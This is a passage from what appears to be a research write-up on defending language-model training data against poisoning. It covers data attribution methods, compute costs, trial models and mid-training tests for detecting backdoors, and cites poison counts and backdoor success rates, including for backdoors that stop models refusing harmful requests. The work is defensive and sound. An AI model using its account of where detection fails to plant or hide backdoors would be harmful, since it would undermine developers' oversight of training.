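Tracing can also be harder when many documents teach the same thing, as poisoned ones do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. As that number rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found by one leading method fell from about 90% to under 10%, and another method's share fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, because the documents shared distinctive words with the question.

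Yu and colleagues found that the important evidence was in a few tokens, but the methods averaged these with all the others in the document. The standard training loss also multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. If the model has learned a planted phrase so well that p is 0.99, this factor cuts the phrase's gradient to a hundredth of its size. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

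The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, traced answers from a 70-billion-parameter model through 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, storing compressed gradients so that later questions could reuse them. The Olmo mix has about 1,000 times as many documents. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open tracing library and includes a speed test on 10 million tokens of pretraining text. The Olmo mix is 590,000 times larger. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports a library 3.2 times faster than the fastest existing ones, but that speedup does not close such a gap.

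Developers could calculate gradients only for the 20 million documents that the strong rule flags. This would take about 2% of the computation needed for the whole dataset, but it would not find any poison the rule had missed. Tracing doesn't need to find every poisoned document, because one confirmed example may reveal a phrase to search for.

### Trial models

The main drawback of all these methods is that someone must first train a model on the poison. If the developer waits for the finished model, they get the evidence only after paying for training. Filtering the data before training avoids this problem, but only for poison that the filter recognises.

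Training a small trial model first would provide the evidence with less computing. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest this could work, since about the same number of poisoned documents affected small and large models. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so training a 600-million-parameter model on the whole corpus would take less than 1% of the computing needed for a 70-billion-parameter model.

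Training on part of the corpus takes even less computing, but the part must contain enough poison, so a small random sample would not work. The 20 million documents that the strong rule flags would include 200 of the 250 poisoned ones and total about 30 billion tokens, the usual amount for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training that model would take about 1/2,300 of the computing needed for the large model.

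It is unclear whether 200 documents would be enough, because in the experiments 100 were too few and 250 were enough. The developer could train on the flagged documents twice, although repeats may teach the model less than new documents would. If the rule caught only 8% of this attacker's documents, the trial model would see 20 of them and probably learn nothing. The developer could avoid relying on the rule by grouping documents by website or supplier and training a trial model on each group. This would work against an attacker who used one source, but not one who spread comments across thousands of sites.

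A corpus may still contain poisoned examples even if a trial model trained on it behaves well. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, the strongest backdoor meant to stop a model refusing harmful requests worked 38% of the time in a 1-billion-parameter model and 82% in an 8-billion-parameter one. For negative sentiment, the rate was 83% in the 1-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The three Llama models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause of the differences. Even so, a trial model could fail to learn a backdoor that the final model would learn. It may also be too weak to carry out a complicated behaviour.

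If a trial model misbehaves, repeatedly halving its training data may not isolate the cause, because each half would contain only about 100 of the 200 poisoned documents, which may be too few to cause the misbehaviour. Tracing the misbehaviour back to training examples is more practical, since gradients take much less computation for a small model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* comes closest to testing this approach. It fine-tunes a summarisation model on suspect data and uses influence to find the poison, with 85% to 92% precision. For models with 400 million parameters, the calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Between 2.5% and 50% of the examples were poisoned, so the test does not show how well the approach would work on a web corpus.

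Developers can also test the large model during training. If an attacker has scattered 1,000 poisoned documents through the corpus, the model will have read about 250 of them a quarter of the way through training. A test that finds the backdoor at that point could save the remaining three-quarters of the cost. If the attacker planted only 250, the backdoor might not appear until training was nearly finished.
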